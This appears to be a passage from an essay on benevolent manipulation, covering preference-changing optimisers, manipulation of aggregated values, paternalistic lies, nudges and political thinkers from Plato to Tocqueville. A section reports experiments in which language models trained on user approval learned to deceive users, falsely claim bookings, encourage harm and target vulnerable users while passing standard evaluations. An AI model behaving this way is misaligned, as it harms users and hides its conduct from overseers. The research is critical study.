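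The rule also needs a clear idea of what doing nothing would be. This is easy for the personal trainer. But a school has to teach something, and whatever it teaches will affect what its pupils want, so a government that runs schools has no neutral policy to compare the others with.

Carroll and colleagues point out that people usually help one another in acceptable ways without any theory of which self should count, and they do not conclude that helping people is impossible. People who help are guided partly by what the other person thinks about being changed. Franklin and colleagues describe *meta-preferences*, which concern what one's own preferences should be, and *preference-change preferences*, which concern how those preferences form. For example, a smoker may want not to want cigarettes. She may welcome a friend's encouragement to quit but object to secret hypnosis, even if both would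 work. Franklin and colleagues use these preferences to separate permissible change from manipulation.

In the model, Bob can express such wishes only indirectly, through the scores he gives to actions. Letting him state them outright would be better, because the agent would then have a reason to consider its method as well as its result. But meta-preferences can change like any other preferences, so an agent that can make Bob a contented believer may also be able to make him grateful for the way it converted him.

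### From one person to a society

The model has only one person. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the changing reward functions could represent the changing preferences of a whole society, but they do not develop this idea. What follows is an inference from their model and uses invented numbers.

Suppose each of the town's 6,000 residents scores a year by the harbour at 5. After a long campaign, they would score a year in the new town at 8. Each resident, judging at the time, scores the campaign and the move together as a loss of 12. The office counts a gain of 3 per resident per year, so the total gain exceeds the loss from the fifth year. The size of the town doesn't affect this result so far, because it multiplies losses and gains equally.

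Some losses do not grow with the population, though. If making the films and lessons lowers welfare by 60,000 units, that is a further loss of 10 per person in the town, and the change produces an overall gain only from the eighth year. In a country of 6 million, the same films and lessons add a loss of 0.01 per person, and the change produces an overall gain from the fifth year. Influencing a whole society can therefore be more worthwhile per person than influencing a few people, especially for an agent that works through schools and mass media.

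A long-run optimiser also has to consider people who do not exist yet. Children born after the campaign will never have loved the harbour, so the office has no original preference of theirs to respect. If the optimiser counts many future generations equally, most of the scores in *W* will come from people whose tastes its policies helped to form. It can't use these people's initial preferences as a guide, and if it uses their current ones, it is rewarded for raising people who are easy to please.

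Changing preferences would also let the planner avoid conflicts between people instead of resolving them. With Prude and Lewd, the planner reached its best total of 14 by making Prude read a book that he wanted nobody to read. If it could give Lewd Prude's preferences, both men would score "nobody reads it" at 10. The total would rise to 20, each man would be free to decide about his own reading, and Sen's cycle would disappear. Sen's theorem applies to methods that must handle any combination of preferences, but this planner can choose a combination that produces no conflict. The change would also leave nobody in the example who wants to read the book.

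A rule that gives every possible self a veto becomes even more restrictive when it covers a whole society. Suppose each resident independently has a 0.001 chance of having a possible self who would object to a plan. The chance that nobody in a town of 6,000 has such a self is 0.999<sup>6000</sup>, or about 1 in 400, so a sea wall that almost everyone wants would probably be vetoed. But if the office relaxes the rule to require only a majority of possible selves, it has to decide how many possible selves each person has and how much each of them counts.

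Finally, the office can no longer check its judgement against residents who have thought independently. After ten years of films and festivals, even the agreement of 6,000 residents may be little evidence that the office is right, because they partly got their opinions from it.

### Changing what goes into the total

An agent can change a society's combined preferences without changing anyone's mind. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) examines AI systems that take their values from society as a whole. He defines manipulation very broadly, to include any action that changes a society's combined values so that the resulting decision suits whoever took the action. Under this definition, both murder and openly teaching ethics can count as manipulation.

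Any system that combines people's values has to settle who counts, how to find out what they value, and how to add up the answers. People can manipulate it at each of these points. Suppose 55 of a town's 100 voters want to stay and 45 want to move. The planning office could get the result it wants in several ways.

- *Who counts.* If 11 of the voters who want to stay die, leave or lose the vote, the movers win by 45 to 44.
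- *What they value.* If the office changes the minds of 6 voters, the movers win by 51 to 49. It could also leave their minds alone and ask a loaded question.
- *How the votes combine.* If the office draws three districts so that 31, 12 and 12 of the voters who want to stay live in them, the movers win two districts out of three.

To change the result of a vote, an optimiser needs to persuade fewer people than it would need to exclude, because each person persuaded takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other. A changed mind is also harder to notice than a missing voter.

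In one of Baum's examples, a country builds a powerful AI system that will follow the combined values of everybody alive. A second country, which has spent its money on weapons, kills the first country's population so that the system will follow the second country's values instead. The system still does what its designers intended. Past killings can have similar effects. Baum argues that the genocide of Indigenous peoples, who tend to place more value on nature and future generations, has reduced the weight those values get in a worldwide total today.

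The manipulators in Baum's paper are mostly people trying to bias a system. An optimiser that both measures preferences and makes policy could use the same methods, though this is a further inference. It would not need to be malicious, or even to regard this as manipulation. For instance, an office that wanted to raise average satisfaction might make it easy for unhappy residents to leave town.

Some of these changes are good. Women's suffrage altered whose values counted, and moral argument alters what people value. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good changes from bad ones. Baum argues that they cannot derive it from the combined values, which would be circular because the standard helps to determine what those values are. For example, if the residents vote on whether the office may reshape their preferences, someone must first decide whether to hold the vote before or after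 the office reshapes them.

Baum lists three possible sources for a standard: existing collective decisions such as laws, a better account of who should count and how, and a moral theory that does not depend on collective preferences. Laws against murder already forbid killing opponents. But an account of who should count might not condemn it, because if it counts only living adults, the dead are left out. An agent that valued only combined preferences would therefore have no reason not to kill people for their opinions, unless it counted their wish to go on living before killing them.

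### Language models trained to win approval

Experiments with language models show what can happen when an agent learns from the approval of people it can influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it to behave safely. The model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who discussed personal problems as they would with a therapist, wanted to book a ticket, asked whether to try something harmful such as smoking, or asked about politics.

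The simulated users gave something like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model to produce more of what users liked and less of what they disliked, then collected new conversations and repeated the process. They used about 128,000 different opening situations, and each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and agreed with extreme political views. It played down the risks of dangerous choices, so that more users made them. When its booking tool failed, it told users it had booked their tickets, or tried to make them doubt whether they should travel.

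In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then ran the therapy conversations with a population in which only 2 per cent did so. The model encouraged harmful behaviour in that small group and went on giving the others suitable advice, so average behaviour across the whole population would look almost normal. The descriptions of the vulnerable users had included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model could still identify them without such hints.

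The usual safeguards helped only partly. Much of the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations remained even when safety examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the problem, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings and steered users away from booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing unusual, and on those tests the model that targeted 2 per cent of users looked no worse than the original.

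The researchers repeated the training with larger models from the Gemma-2 family and again found much more harmful behaviour. The main weakness of all this evidence is that no real people took part. The researchers also call the harmful-choice task unrealistic, because simulated users who made the harmful choice always had a good experience and rated the conversation highly. They cite a concurrent study with real people, by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human ratings became better at misleading raters about factual and coding questions. That study supports the general pattern, but not the more extreme behaviour in the simulated therapy sessions.

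The experiments also do not test the theorem about long horizons. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. Their results are closer to the clickbait case, in which an agent that plans only one step ahead can already increase its reward by exploiting people.

The model's objective was approval rather than welfare, so its behaviour cannot show what a benevolent optimiser would do. But a planner that measured welfare by what people say about their lives would be in a similar position, because it too would learn from a signal it could influence.

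The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning privately before it replied to users in the therapy task. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it was often willing to deceive users for what it claimed was their benefit. This looks like paternalistic manipulation, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Training had rewarded the advice and never included the written reasoning, so the concern for users may be a justification the model produced for behaviour it had already acquired.

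## What do studies show about steering people for their own good?

Anyone who steers other people for their own good has to judge what is good for them. If the steering involves deception, it also matters how people react when they find out, and whether an open method would have worked as well. Researchers have studied all three questions, though mostly with small sums of money, invented situations or simulated people.

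### Mill's argument from self-knowledge

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people are usually the best judges of their own interests. About their own feelings and circumstances, he wrote, the most ordinary man or woman has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by any one else". Ann knows what she owes, how much she dislikes hospitals and which neighbours she would miss. An official deciding for her has to rely on general assumptions about people like her, which may be false or may not apply to her. Mill therefore thought that when the public interferes in purely personal matters, it probably does so wrongly and in the wrong place.

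Mill's argument is strongest when it concerns a person's own feelings and circumstances. Ron knew better than anyone how his pneumonia felt, but he was wrong about which medicine would cure it. Showing that people often choose badly doesn't refute Mill, because he was comparing them with outsiders, who might choose even worse. Testing his claim therefore requires evidence about how well outsiders choose.

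### Strangers who restrict each other's choices

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) studied such outsiders in *What Motivates Paternalism?* They recruited 303 people at a laboratory in Cologne and asked them to decide which of three payments a later participant could have. One of the menus was:

| Option | Paid today | Paid in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 |
| Middle | €2 | €9 |
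| Least patient | €4 | €2 |

Someone who takes the least patient option instead of the most patient one gets €4 now and gives up €13 later. That choice may make sense to someone who can't afford dinner, though it otherwise looks like a mistake.

The researchers call the people making these decisions choice architects. They earned nothing from their decisions, which each had a one-in-four chance of affecting a real participant. They could send a message or mark an option as inadvisable, so they did not need to remove an option just to express an opinion. The later participants ranked all three options without knowing which were available, and got the highest-ranked one that remained.

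The choice architects removed the least patient option 33 per cent of the time, the middle one 12 per cent and the most patient one 5 per cent. About 38 per cent of them never removed anything. Most of those who removed options seem to have meant well. When they restricted someone's options, they said this was better for the person in 65 per cent of cases and worse in about a quarter. A second measure, in which they could change the other person's payment, gave no statistically clear result for the restrictions they had chosen themselves.

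Economists often justify restricting people's options by saying that immediate rewards tempt people into choices they would otherwise reject. Researchers tested this in one experiment by delaying every payment by a week, so that nobody could get money immediately. The people setting the options restricted choice at least as much as when immediate payment was possible, which suggests that they disapproved of impatience in general.

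Participants who could limit another person's options took account of what that person was like. They were stricter with people who called themselves impatient and often regretted their decisions than with people who were impatient and happy about it. But when they knew nothing about the person, they tended to impose their own ideals. Among participants who ever removed an option, the most patient allowed others about €1 less in early payment than the least patient did, a fifth of the largest difference possible in the study.

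Choice architects also overestimated how similar other people were to them. The least patient expected unrestricted participants to take about €1.30 more immediately than the most patient expected. This misled the patient ones about how strict they were being. On average, choice architects expected their restrictions to change what 9.5 per cent of people received, but the true figure was 5.6 per cent. Yet among the most patient quarter of those who restricted anything, 29.5 per cent underestimated how many people they would affect, compared with 9 per cent of the least patient quarter. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that these interventions were misguided even by the choice architects' own aims.

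The same people's decisions in the laboratory predicted their support for real paternalistic policies in a neighbouring country. Lighter drinkers, for example, were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes there. The participants were amateurs dealing with small sums and strangers, and an experienced professional might do better. The experiment also did not measure whether anyone's life went better with fewer options.

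### Doctors and cancer patients

For a long time, many doctors hid cancer diagnoses from patients for the patients' own good. Oken (1961), in *What to Tell Cancer Patients*, surveyed 219 doctors at a Chicago hospital and found that about 90 per cent preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Novack, Plumer and colleagues (1979), in *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, sent the same questionnaire to 699 doctors at a university hospital, and 97 per cent of the 264 who replied preferred to tell patients.

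In both surveys, the doctors said clinical experience had influenced their policy more than anything else, yet one group had concluded that patients should not know and the other that they should. One explanation is that a doctor who almost never tells patients the truth rarely sees how they cope with it. He may remember the few who took it badly and never learn that most of the patients he didn't tell would have wanted to know.

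These surveys don't prove that the doctors of 1961 misjudged their own patients. They covered different hospitals, and most doctors sent the second questionnaire did not answer it. By 1979, treatments had improved and people talked about cancer more openly. The researchers also asked doctors about their preferences but did not ask patients whether they had been better off. Still, the reversal gives a good reason to distrust a benevolent expert who cites experience as proof that deception helps, because an expert who deceives people sees less of how they respond to the truth.

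### Models that vote for people's long-term interests

Language models draw on far more written knowledge than one doctor could acquire, so they might be better judges of people's interests. Fulay and colleagues tested this with 100 imaginary American voters, using biographies generated by GPT-4o. Four models voted on behalf of each voter on 15 policies and on an oppositely worded version of each. Experts broadly agree on five of the policies, including childhood vaccination and limits on carbon emissions. The other ten, on issues such as abortion and immigration, are contested.

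The models voted in two ways. As delegates, they predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they scored from 0 to 100 how good each outcome would be for that person in the short term and in the long term, and the researchers combined the scores into a vote. (In another version, the models scored six successive five-year periods.)

One imaginary voter, Maria, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. As a delegate, a model predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it gave these scores:

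| Maria's vote | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 55 | 70 |
| No | 75 | 50 |

If *α* is the weight on the short term and 1 − *α* the weight on the long term, the trustee votes yes when

55*α* + 70(1 − *α*) > 75*α* + 50(1 − *α*)

which is true whenever *α* is below 0.5. A designer who cares mainly about the long term thus gets a yes vote from Maria, and one who cares mainly about the short term gets a no. Maria herself has no say in the choice of *α*.

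When the models judged long-term interests instead of predicting votes, average support for increasing immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent, and support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 to nearly 100 per cent.

When asked for their own opinions, with no voter involved, all four models supported more immigration and limits on carbon emissions. Judging a voter's interests therefore moved the votes towards the model's own opinion on both issues. This was a benefit on carbon emissions, because the model's opinion matches the expert consensus and voters who hadn't followed the science got a better-informed decision. On immigration, where experts have no agreed answer and people disagree partly because they value different things, it was a bias that replaced the voters' values with the model's own.

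The experiment can't show whether the benefit came from good judgement about voters' interests. The models' own opinions agreed with the experts on almost every consensus issue, so a model that always voted its own opinion would also have looked well informed. A better test would include issues where a model's opinion conflicts with the expert consensus.

The change affected some voters much more than others. This table gives the share of votes on contested issues that agreed with the model's own opinion:

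| Imaginary voters | Model predicts the vote | Model judges long-term interests |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On consensus issues, Republicans and people on low incomes also moved most towards the experts, so the same groups received more of both the benefit and the bias.

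Some of the trustee votes were incoherent. When GPT-4o mini judged long-term interests, it voted to raise tariffs on behalf of 97 per cent of the voters, but when the researchers reversed the wording, it voted to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them. Fulay and colleagues suspect that this small model was too weak to produce reliable scores. Newer models have replaced all four models and may behave differently.

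The larger limitation is that no real voters took part. The predicted votes may be stereotypes of Republicans or poor people, and nobody can ask Maria whether universal healthcare served her interests. Fulay and colleagues suggest finding out whether real people would endorse this kind of judgement once they understood what they might lose by it.

The choice architects and the models both pushed others towards their own ideals. This is especially dangerous in an agent that maximises a sum. Suppose the planning office estimates how attached each of 6,000 residents is to the harbour. If its errors are independent and typically about 10 units in either direction, they mostly cancel out, and its estimate of the average will typically be off by only 10/√6000, or about 0.13. But if the office doesn't care for the sea and underestimates everyone's attachment by 2 units, its average will be off by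 2 however many residents it studies. A single optimiser would also apply the same ideals to everybody, whereas the ideals of many independent paternalists would at least vary.

### Advisers who only please

An adviser that avoids imposing its own ideals can still serve people badly by telling them whatever they want to hear. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Position*, a paper about people who ask language models for help with relationships, difficult decisions and long-term goals. People who rate a model's answers during training can tell at once whether an answer is pleasant, but it may take weeks to find out whether the advice was good.

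Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily followed personal advice from AI systems but that their well-being did not improve. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that flattering models made users more dependent on the system and less inclined to act for the benefit of others. The second study is better evidence against flattery, because advice can fail to improve well-being for many reasons besides flattery.

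These results count against a planner that does whatever people ask. An adviser that praises every plan Ann makes may respect her stated preferences today but leave her with regrets she could have avoided.

But an adviser can disagree with Ann without steering her secretly. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional mode in which the model aims at users' long-term well-being. Users would decide whether the model should carry out requests, think problems through with them or challenge them as a coach would. The model would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and users could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues do not test whether people would choose such a mode or benefit from it. If few people chose it, a benevolent optimiser would again have a reason to steer them without asking.

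### How people react to a well-meant lie

In *Paternalistic lies* (2018), Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg studied people who discover that someone has lied to them for their own good. They define a paternalistic lie as one meant to help but based on a guess about what the other person wants. For example, Joe praises Bob's poor presentation because he assumes criticism would crush Bob, who might have preferred to learn how to improve. They contrast such lies with ones that both people know are in the target's interest.

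They ran seven studies with 2,260 participants in total. Five of these used a game, which Lupoli (2018) describes in his dissertation, *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying*. It went as follows:

1. A participant heard that another player, the sender, knew the result of a coin toss.
2. The sender told the participant that the coin had landed on heads or on tails, and the participant then chose one of the two.
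3. The participant learned that the coin had in fact landed on heads. A correct answer earned one reward and a wrong answer earned another, and the sender had known this all along.

A sender who said "tails" had lied to get the participant the second reward, and the sender's own pay did not depend on the message. In the first study, one reward was a fairly safe gamble for a small amount and the other was a riskier gamble for a larger amount. People who compared them beforehand liked them about equally on average, so a sender could only guess which one a particular participant would prefer.

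A computer, not a real sender, produced the messages, so the researchers also deceived their participants. In a separate pilot study, 148 people played the sender, and those who lied generally said they did it in the other person's interest.

Participants thought well of senders whose lies had clearly left them better off. But they judged paternalistic liars more harshly than honest senders, saying that the liars did not really mean well, had violated their autonomy and had misjudged what they wanted. They disliked these lies even when the lies brought them the reward they preferred. According to Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie*, liars who said afterwards "I only meant to help" gained no moral credit, although Lupoli and colleagues report that explaining good intentions reduced some of the other harmful effects.

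These results make it less likely that residents would forgive a planner's lie once they were living happily in the new town, since a good outcome did not stop participants from objecting. Participants also doubted the liar's good intentions, and residents could easily doubt those of a planning office that really was benevolent.

Residents may not know that a lie serves their interests, even if the office has studied them so thoroughly that it no longer needs to guess. Lupoli does treat paternalism in lies as a matter of degree, and Joe guesses less if he and Bob have often talked about how Bob likes to receive criticism. But a lie counts as clearly beneficial only if the target also knows that it serves his interests. Data that the office keeps to itself can make its prediction more accurate without giving residents that knowledge. Residents who move inland also gain safety but lose the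 harbour, and people value that trade-off differently, much as they do the two gambles.

The sums in the game were small and the players were strangers. A patient might react differently to a doctor she had trusted for years, though the researchers also found a dislike of paternalistic lies in more realistic written scenarios. More importantly, every participant who was lied to found out. The game therefore measures part of the damage from exposure, which is included in *L* in the coastal town example. It gives no evidence of harm from a lie that nobody discovers.

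### Does a nudge have to be secret?

Secrecy helps a benevolent agent only if people would resist the same influence when they could see it. Some evidence suggests that they do. Psychologists call the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom *reactance*. Lupoli cites research in which shoppers became more opposed to experts' recommendations when these contradicted their first impressions. Nudges allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can use the same nudge with and without an explanation.

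*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies, with over 2 million participants in total, and found that nudges had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's behaviour ordinarily varies. If behaviour follows a bell curve, an effect of this size means that a random person from the nudged group would do more of what the nudge encourages than a random person from the other group about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the nudge had no effect.

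This average may be much too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish successful experiments than failed ones. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this publication bias in their own data. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data, adjusted for this bias, and estimated an average of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. With an average of 0.04, the 62 per cent falls to 51 per cent.

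The low estimate depends on assumptions about which results researchers leave unpublished, but the high one depends on the published studies being representative, which is harder to believe. Neither is a good guide to how well a particular nudge will work, because the studies cover methods as different as reminders, labels and preset options, and their results vary widely. Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges may work even if the average effect is close to zero. Mertens and colleagues found that changing how options are arranged worked better than describing them differently.

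Preset options, or defaults, are a method of this kind. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, gave about 500 people in a laboratory the chance to contribute money towards reducing carbon emissions. One group saw no preset contribution. The other four saw one, with different explanations:

- The first of these groups received no explanation.
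- Another learned that the preset amount might influence them.
- Another learned its purpose, which was to encourage higher contributions.
- The last learned both.

The default raised contributions, and none of the explanations changed its effect by a statistically significant amount. If this holds more generally, an agent that uses defaults gains little by hiding them. A person may keep a preset amount because changing it takes effort or because it looks like a recommendation, and both reasons can still apply after she reads the explanation.

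However, the experiment can't rule out that openness weakens defaults somewhat. With about 100 people in each group, a comparison between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.28 standard deviations. That is more than half the average effect Mertens and colleagues reported, so an explanation could have removed a good part of the default's effect without the researchers detecting it. The contributions also mainly helped other people, and participants might resist a default more if it was meant to protect them from their own mistakes.

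The result doesn't extend to methods that depend on a false belief, such as exaggerating the flood figures.

The better open methods work, the less reason a benevolent optimiser has to deceive. In the coastal town, an honest campaign had a 0.5 chance of winning and an exaggerated one had a 0.8 chance, so the office lied if *L* was below 60 lives. If a fully disclosed nudge raised the honest campaign's chance to 0.65, that campaign would save 26 expected lives instead of 20, and the threshold for *L* would fall to 30. If the nudge raised the chance only to 0.52, the threshold would fall only to 56.

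## Why have political thinkers defended or feared a kindly hidden ruler?

Plato thought rulers should deceive citizens for the city's good, and Mill defended despotism over peoples he judged unready for liberty. Critics of benevolent rulers make three complaints. The ruler may be wrong about what is good for people. People who have everything managed for them may lose the ability to govern themselves. And being subject to someone else's power may be bad even when he uses it well. A wise and kind ruler would mostly escape the first complaint, but it is less clear that he would escape the others.

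### Plato's lie and his lottery

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates designs an ideal city and proposes telling its people a "noble lie". They would hear that they only dreamed their upbringing and education while the earth was forming them underground, so the land is their mother and their fellow citizens are their brothers. They would also hear that a god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers who help them, and iron and brass into the farmers and craftsmen. Socrates hopes the story will make people care more about the city and one another. His companion Glaucon doubts that the first generation would believe it but thinks their descendants might.

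The metals do not create a strictly hereditary caste. Golden parents may have a silver child. Rulers must send their sons to work as farmers or craftsmen if the sons have iron or brass in them, and must promote a craftsman's child who has gold. To enforce this, the story includes an oracle that the city will fall if a man of iron or brass rules it. So the lie restrains the rulers as well as the ruled. Schwartz argues in *Falsehood and Lies in Plato's Political Thought* that the lie's first half also protects the philosophers' claim to rule, by making their education look natural and hiding what was false in it.

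Socrates would like even the rulers to believe the story of the metals. If they did, no insiders would know the truth and be able to exploit it, but nobody could correct the story either. A ruler who believes in the metals has little reason to ask whether the city's way of detecting gold in people works.

In Book V of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates wants the city to breed its guardians, the class of soldiers and rulers, as Glaucon breeds hunting dogs. The best men should have children with the best women as often as possible, the worst with the worst as seldom as possible, and the city should rear only the children of the best. Couples pair off at festivals by drawing lots, which the rulers secretly rig so that a man who keeps losing blames his luck instead of them. Young men who fight well win extra chances to sleep with women, which gives the rulers a respectable excuse for having them father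 more children. Only the rulers may know about the rigging, because the other guardians would quarrel if they found out.

Robert Goodin, whose definition Noggle discusses, described manipulation in 1980 as power used deceptively and against what its targets would otherwise have wanted. The lottery fits that definition closely. The rigging would also be hard to keep secret. Suppose 1,000 men enter ten lotteries and half of them win each time. If the draws are fair, about one man will lose all ten, but if the rulers rig every draw against the same 300 men, at least 300 will. Each of them could blame bad luck until he compared his record with the others'. The rulers would have to stop the losers from talking to one another or give them another explanation for the pattern.

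Socrates justifies both deceptions by comparing falsehood to a drug, which is useful in a doctor's hands and dangerous in anyone else's. The rulers are the doctors in this comparison, and he wants them chosen carefully. Candidates are tested from childhood with hardship, frights and pleasures to see whether anything can make them forget the city's interest. Rulers may own no land, houses or money beyond necessities, in case they begin to prey on the citizens they are meant to protect.

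These safeguards address the danger of corrupt rulers better than they address the weakness in comparing rulers to doctors. A patient goes to a doctor because she wants to be well, and she can usually tell whether the treatment worked. The man who loses the lottery never asked for a better-bred city, and he loses out so that others may benefit. Socrates also says, a few lines before the noble lie, that being deceived about the truth is bad for people and that they never give up a true belief willingly. By his own account, then, the lie harms those who believe it. To defend it, he has to hold that unity is worth that harm and that the city could not achieve unity honestly.

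### Mill's exception for colonial rule

Mill is famous for opposing paternalism, but he excludes whole societies from the principle of liberty in *On Liberty*. The principle does not apply to children or, for the same reason, to "backward states of society", which he likens to childhood. He writes that despotism is a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided that it aims at their improvement and actually achieves it. Once people can improve through free and equal discussion, nobody may compel them for their own good. Until then, Mill thinks, the best they can hope for is a ruler like Akbar or Charlemagne.

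Mill says a ruler who wants to improve such a people may use "any expedients" that will achieve an end the ruler perhaps could not reach otherwise. Read literally, that includes deceiving them.

From 1823 to 1858, Mill worked for the East India Company, which governed much of India. He published *On Liberty* in 1859. In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he says that "barbarians" have no rights as a nation, except a right to treatment that will prepare them to become one as soon as possible. He grants that the ordinary moral rules between individuals still protect them.

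In *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, Chiu and Taylor read Mill's exception as part of a theory of how peoples become democratic. The despot has to reform institutions and teach habits such as obedience and hard work, and if he succeeds, he makes himself unnecessary. Taylor finds a similar idea in Kant, who he thinks supported enlightened absolute monarchs as part of a transition to self-government that they would begin themselves.

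A despot of this kind is easier to defend than Plato's rulers, who never plan to give up power. But he decides when his subjects are ready. Mill's test is whether they can improve through discussion, and a ruler who restricts discussion learns little about that. A colonial government also stands to lose revenue and careers by declaring its subjects ready, and those subjects have no say in the decision. Akbar, Mill's own example of such a despot, held debates at his court in the 1570s between scholars of several religions, so at least some of his subjects could already do what Mill thought they were not yet ready for.

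### Conly's open coercion

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that governments should coerce people for their own good much more often than Mill would allow, but through laws that everyone can read. She draws on psychological research on how badly people choose the means to their own ends. A smoker may want a long and healthy life more than he wants cigarettes, but underestimate his risk and keep putting off quitting. Conly thinks respecting his choice does little for him, and she would ban cigarettes.

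She sets four conditions for such a law. It must prevent something that defeats people's own long-term goals, it must work, its benefits must exceed its costs, and it must be the most efficient way to get the result. The first condition makes her a weak paternalist in Dworkin's sense, since she claims to correct people's choice of means and leave their ends alone. She is also wary of nudges, which she thinks manipulate people and often fail because they leave everyone free to make the same mistake.

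If the coastal town's planning office took Conly's advice, it would publish the true flood figures and ask the legislature to order the move. Residents could dispute the figures, campaign against the law and vote out the people who passed it. The law could fairly target residents who had misunderstood the risk, but not those who understood it and valued the harbour more than their safety, because moving them would defeat their goals.

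Many of Conly's readers think she gives autonomy too little weight, but her argument separates two questions that Plato treats as one. An official may have good reasons to override a choice but no good reason to hide that she is doing so. The defender of a hidden ruler therefore needs a further argument, presumably that the public would reject the open law and that the secret method would work.

### Fear of a mistaken ruler

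Mill thinks that rulers whom nobody contradicts are especially likely to be wrong. He observes in *On Liberty* that absolute princes usually feel completely confident in their opinions on nearly every subject. He argues that people may rely on an opinion only if others have been free to refute it and have failed.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill also attacks the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. To govern well, he argues, the despot would need correct and detailed information about every branch of the administration in every district. He would also have to oversee all of it within a twenty-four-hour day, or else find people in the population able and honest enough to do it for him. A hidden ruler would have an even harder job, because people who noticed a mistake would not know whom to tell.

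Even if the ruler manages it, Kant would still object, because he thought there was no single idea of happiness for a ruler to get right. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), he argues that people disagree about what happiness is and keep changing their minds, so no general law can rest on it. A defender can answer that nearly everyone wants safety and health, whatever else they want, and that a ruler who knew his subjects well enough could treat them differently where their ideas of happiness differ. If Kant's argument is about the limits of what a ruler can know, it fails once we assume that the ruler is wise.

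Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises the difficulty that, if paternalism usually does more harm than good and nobody can pick out the exceptions in advance, people who choose rules by their consequences should not have a rule that allows it. Residents under a hidden ruler are in this position because they cannot tell whether he is wise or foolish. A wise ruler can reply that he is deciding what to do himself, not writing rules for other rulers. This is a fair answer if he really is wise and has good grounds for knowing it, since the complaint about error then no longer applies to him.

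### Tocqueville's perpetual childhood

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who had travelled through the United States, feared rulers who would look after people well. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he predicts a kind of despotism so new that he cannot find a name for it. He imagines a crowd of equal citizens, each absorbed in family, friends and small pleasures. Above them stands a power that is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It protects them, foresees their needs and manages their main concerns. It would be like a parent if it prepared them for adulthood, but it tries to keep them in perpetual childhood.

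The power Tocqueville feared seldom forces anyone to act. It covers society with small, complicated rules, so people gradually lose the habit of using their own will. He thought control over small matters did more damage than control over great ones, because people meet it every day but have to obey a great command only now and then.

Tocqueville did not think elections solved the problem. Citizens "shake off their state of dependence just long enough to select their master" and then return to it. He still thought an elected guardian was far better than an unelected one, partly because people who obey a government they elected can at least imagine that they are obeying themselves. But he expected people who had given up managing their own affairs to eventually choose their rulers badly too.

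Mill argues that few people will take the trouble to think about public questions if their conclusions can have no effect, so most would stop even under a perfect despot. He thinks they would also care less about others, because people stop caring about a country when they have no part in running it. He even says that in an advanced country, a good despot does more harm than a bad one. The mild rule of Augustus, he claims, left the Romans without the spirit to resist Tiberius. This is his interpretation of a single case, and he does not compare the Romans with peoples who lived under harsher rulers.

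A ruler can come to look more necessary for the same reason. Suppose that he decides public questions well 90 per cent of the time and the residents would do so 80 per cent of the time. If the residents lose 2 percentage points for each year without practice, after twenty years they will decide well only 40 per cent of the time. The ruler's advantage will have grown from 10 points to 50, and he can honestly cite it as a reason to stay.

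Tocqueville and Mill both assume a ruler who governs well, so their complaint applies even to a kind and wise one. A better defence is that a wise ruler would count people's abilities as part of their welfare and make sure they had some practice in using them. Dworkin describes a similar justification of paternalism, in which a person loses some autonomy now to have more later. Mill agreed that a despot could educate his people, but thought that real education would make them demand control over their own lives. The despot would then have to give way or stop educating them.

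Mill makes a similar argument about a despot who permits a free press and elected councils. Sooner or later, the public will oppose him on something. If he gives in, he becomes a constitutional king, and if he refuses, he faces a lasting conflict with his people, which Mill expects him to lose.

A hidden ruler can avoid that choice by influencing public opinion before it turns against him. He also does not leave people idle. The residents of the coastal town hold meetings, read the flood figures, argue and vote, so Mill's account of passivity does not describe them. Secret rule may therefore preserve the habits of self-government better than the open guardianship that Tocqueville feared.

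It may not preserve the ability, however. A learner driver whose instructor secretly uses a second brake pedal gets plenty of practice at steering and signalling. But whenever she takes a corner too fast, the car slows down anyway, and she concludes that her speed was fine. Residents who vote on false figures similarly conclude that their officials' warnings were sound and that their own debate worked. The ruler could reduce the damage by interfering rarely and letting small mistakes take their course. But he would have to accept some bad outcomes for the sake of the residents' education, so how much skill they kept would depend on how highly he valued it.

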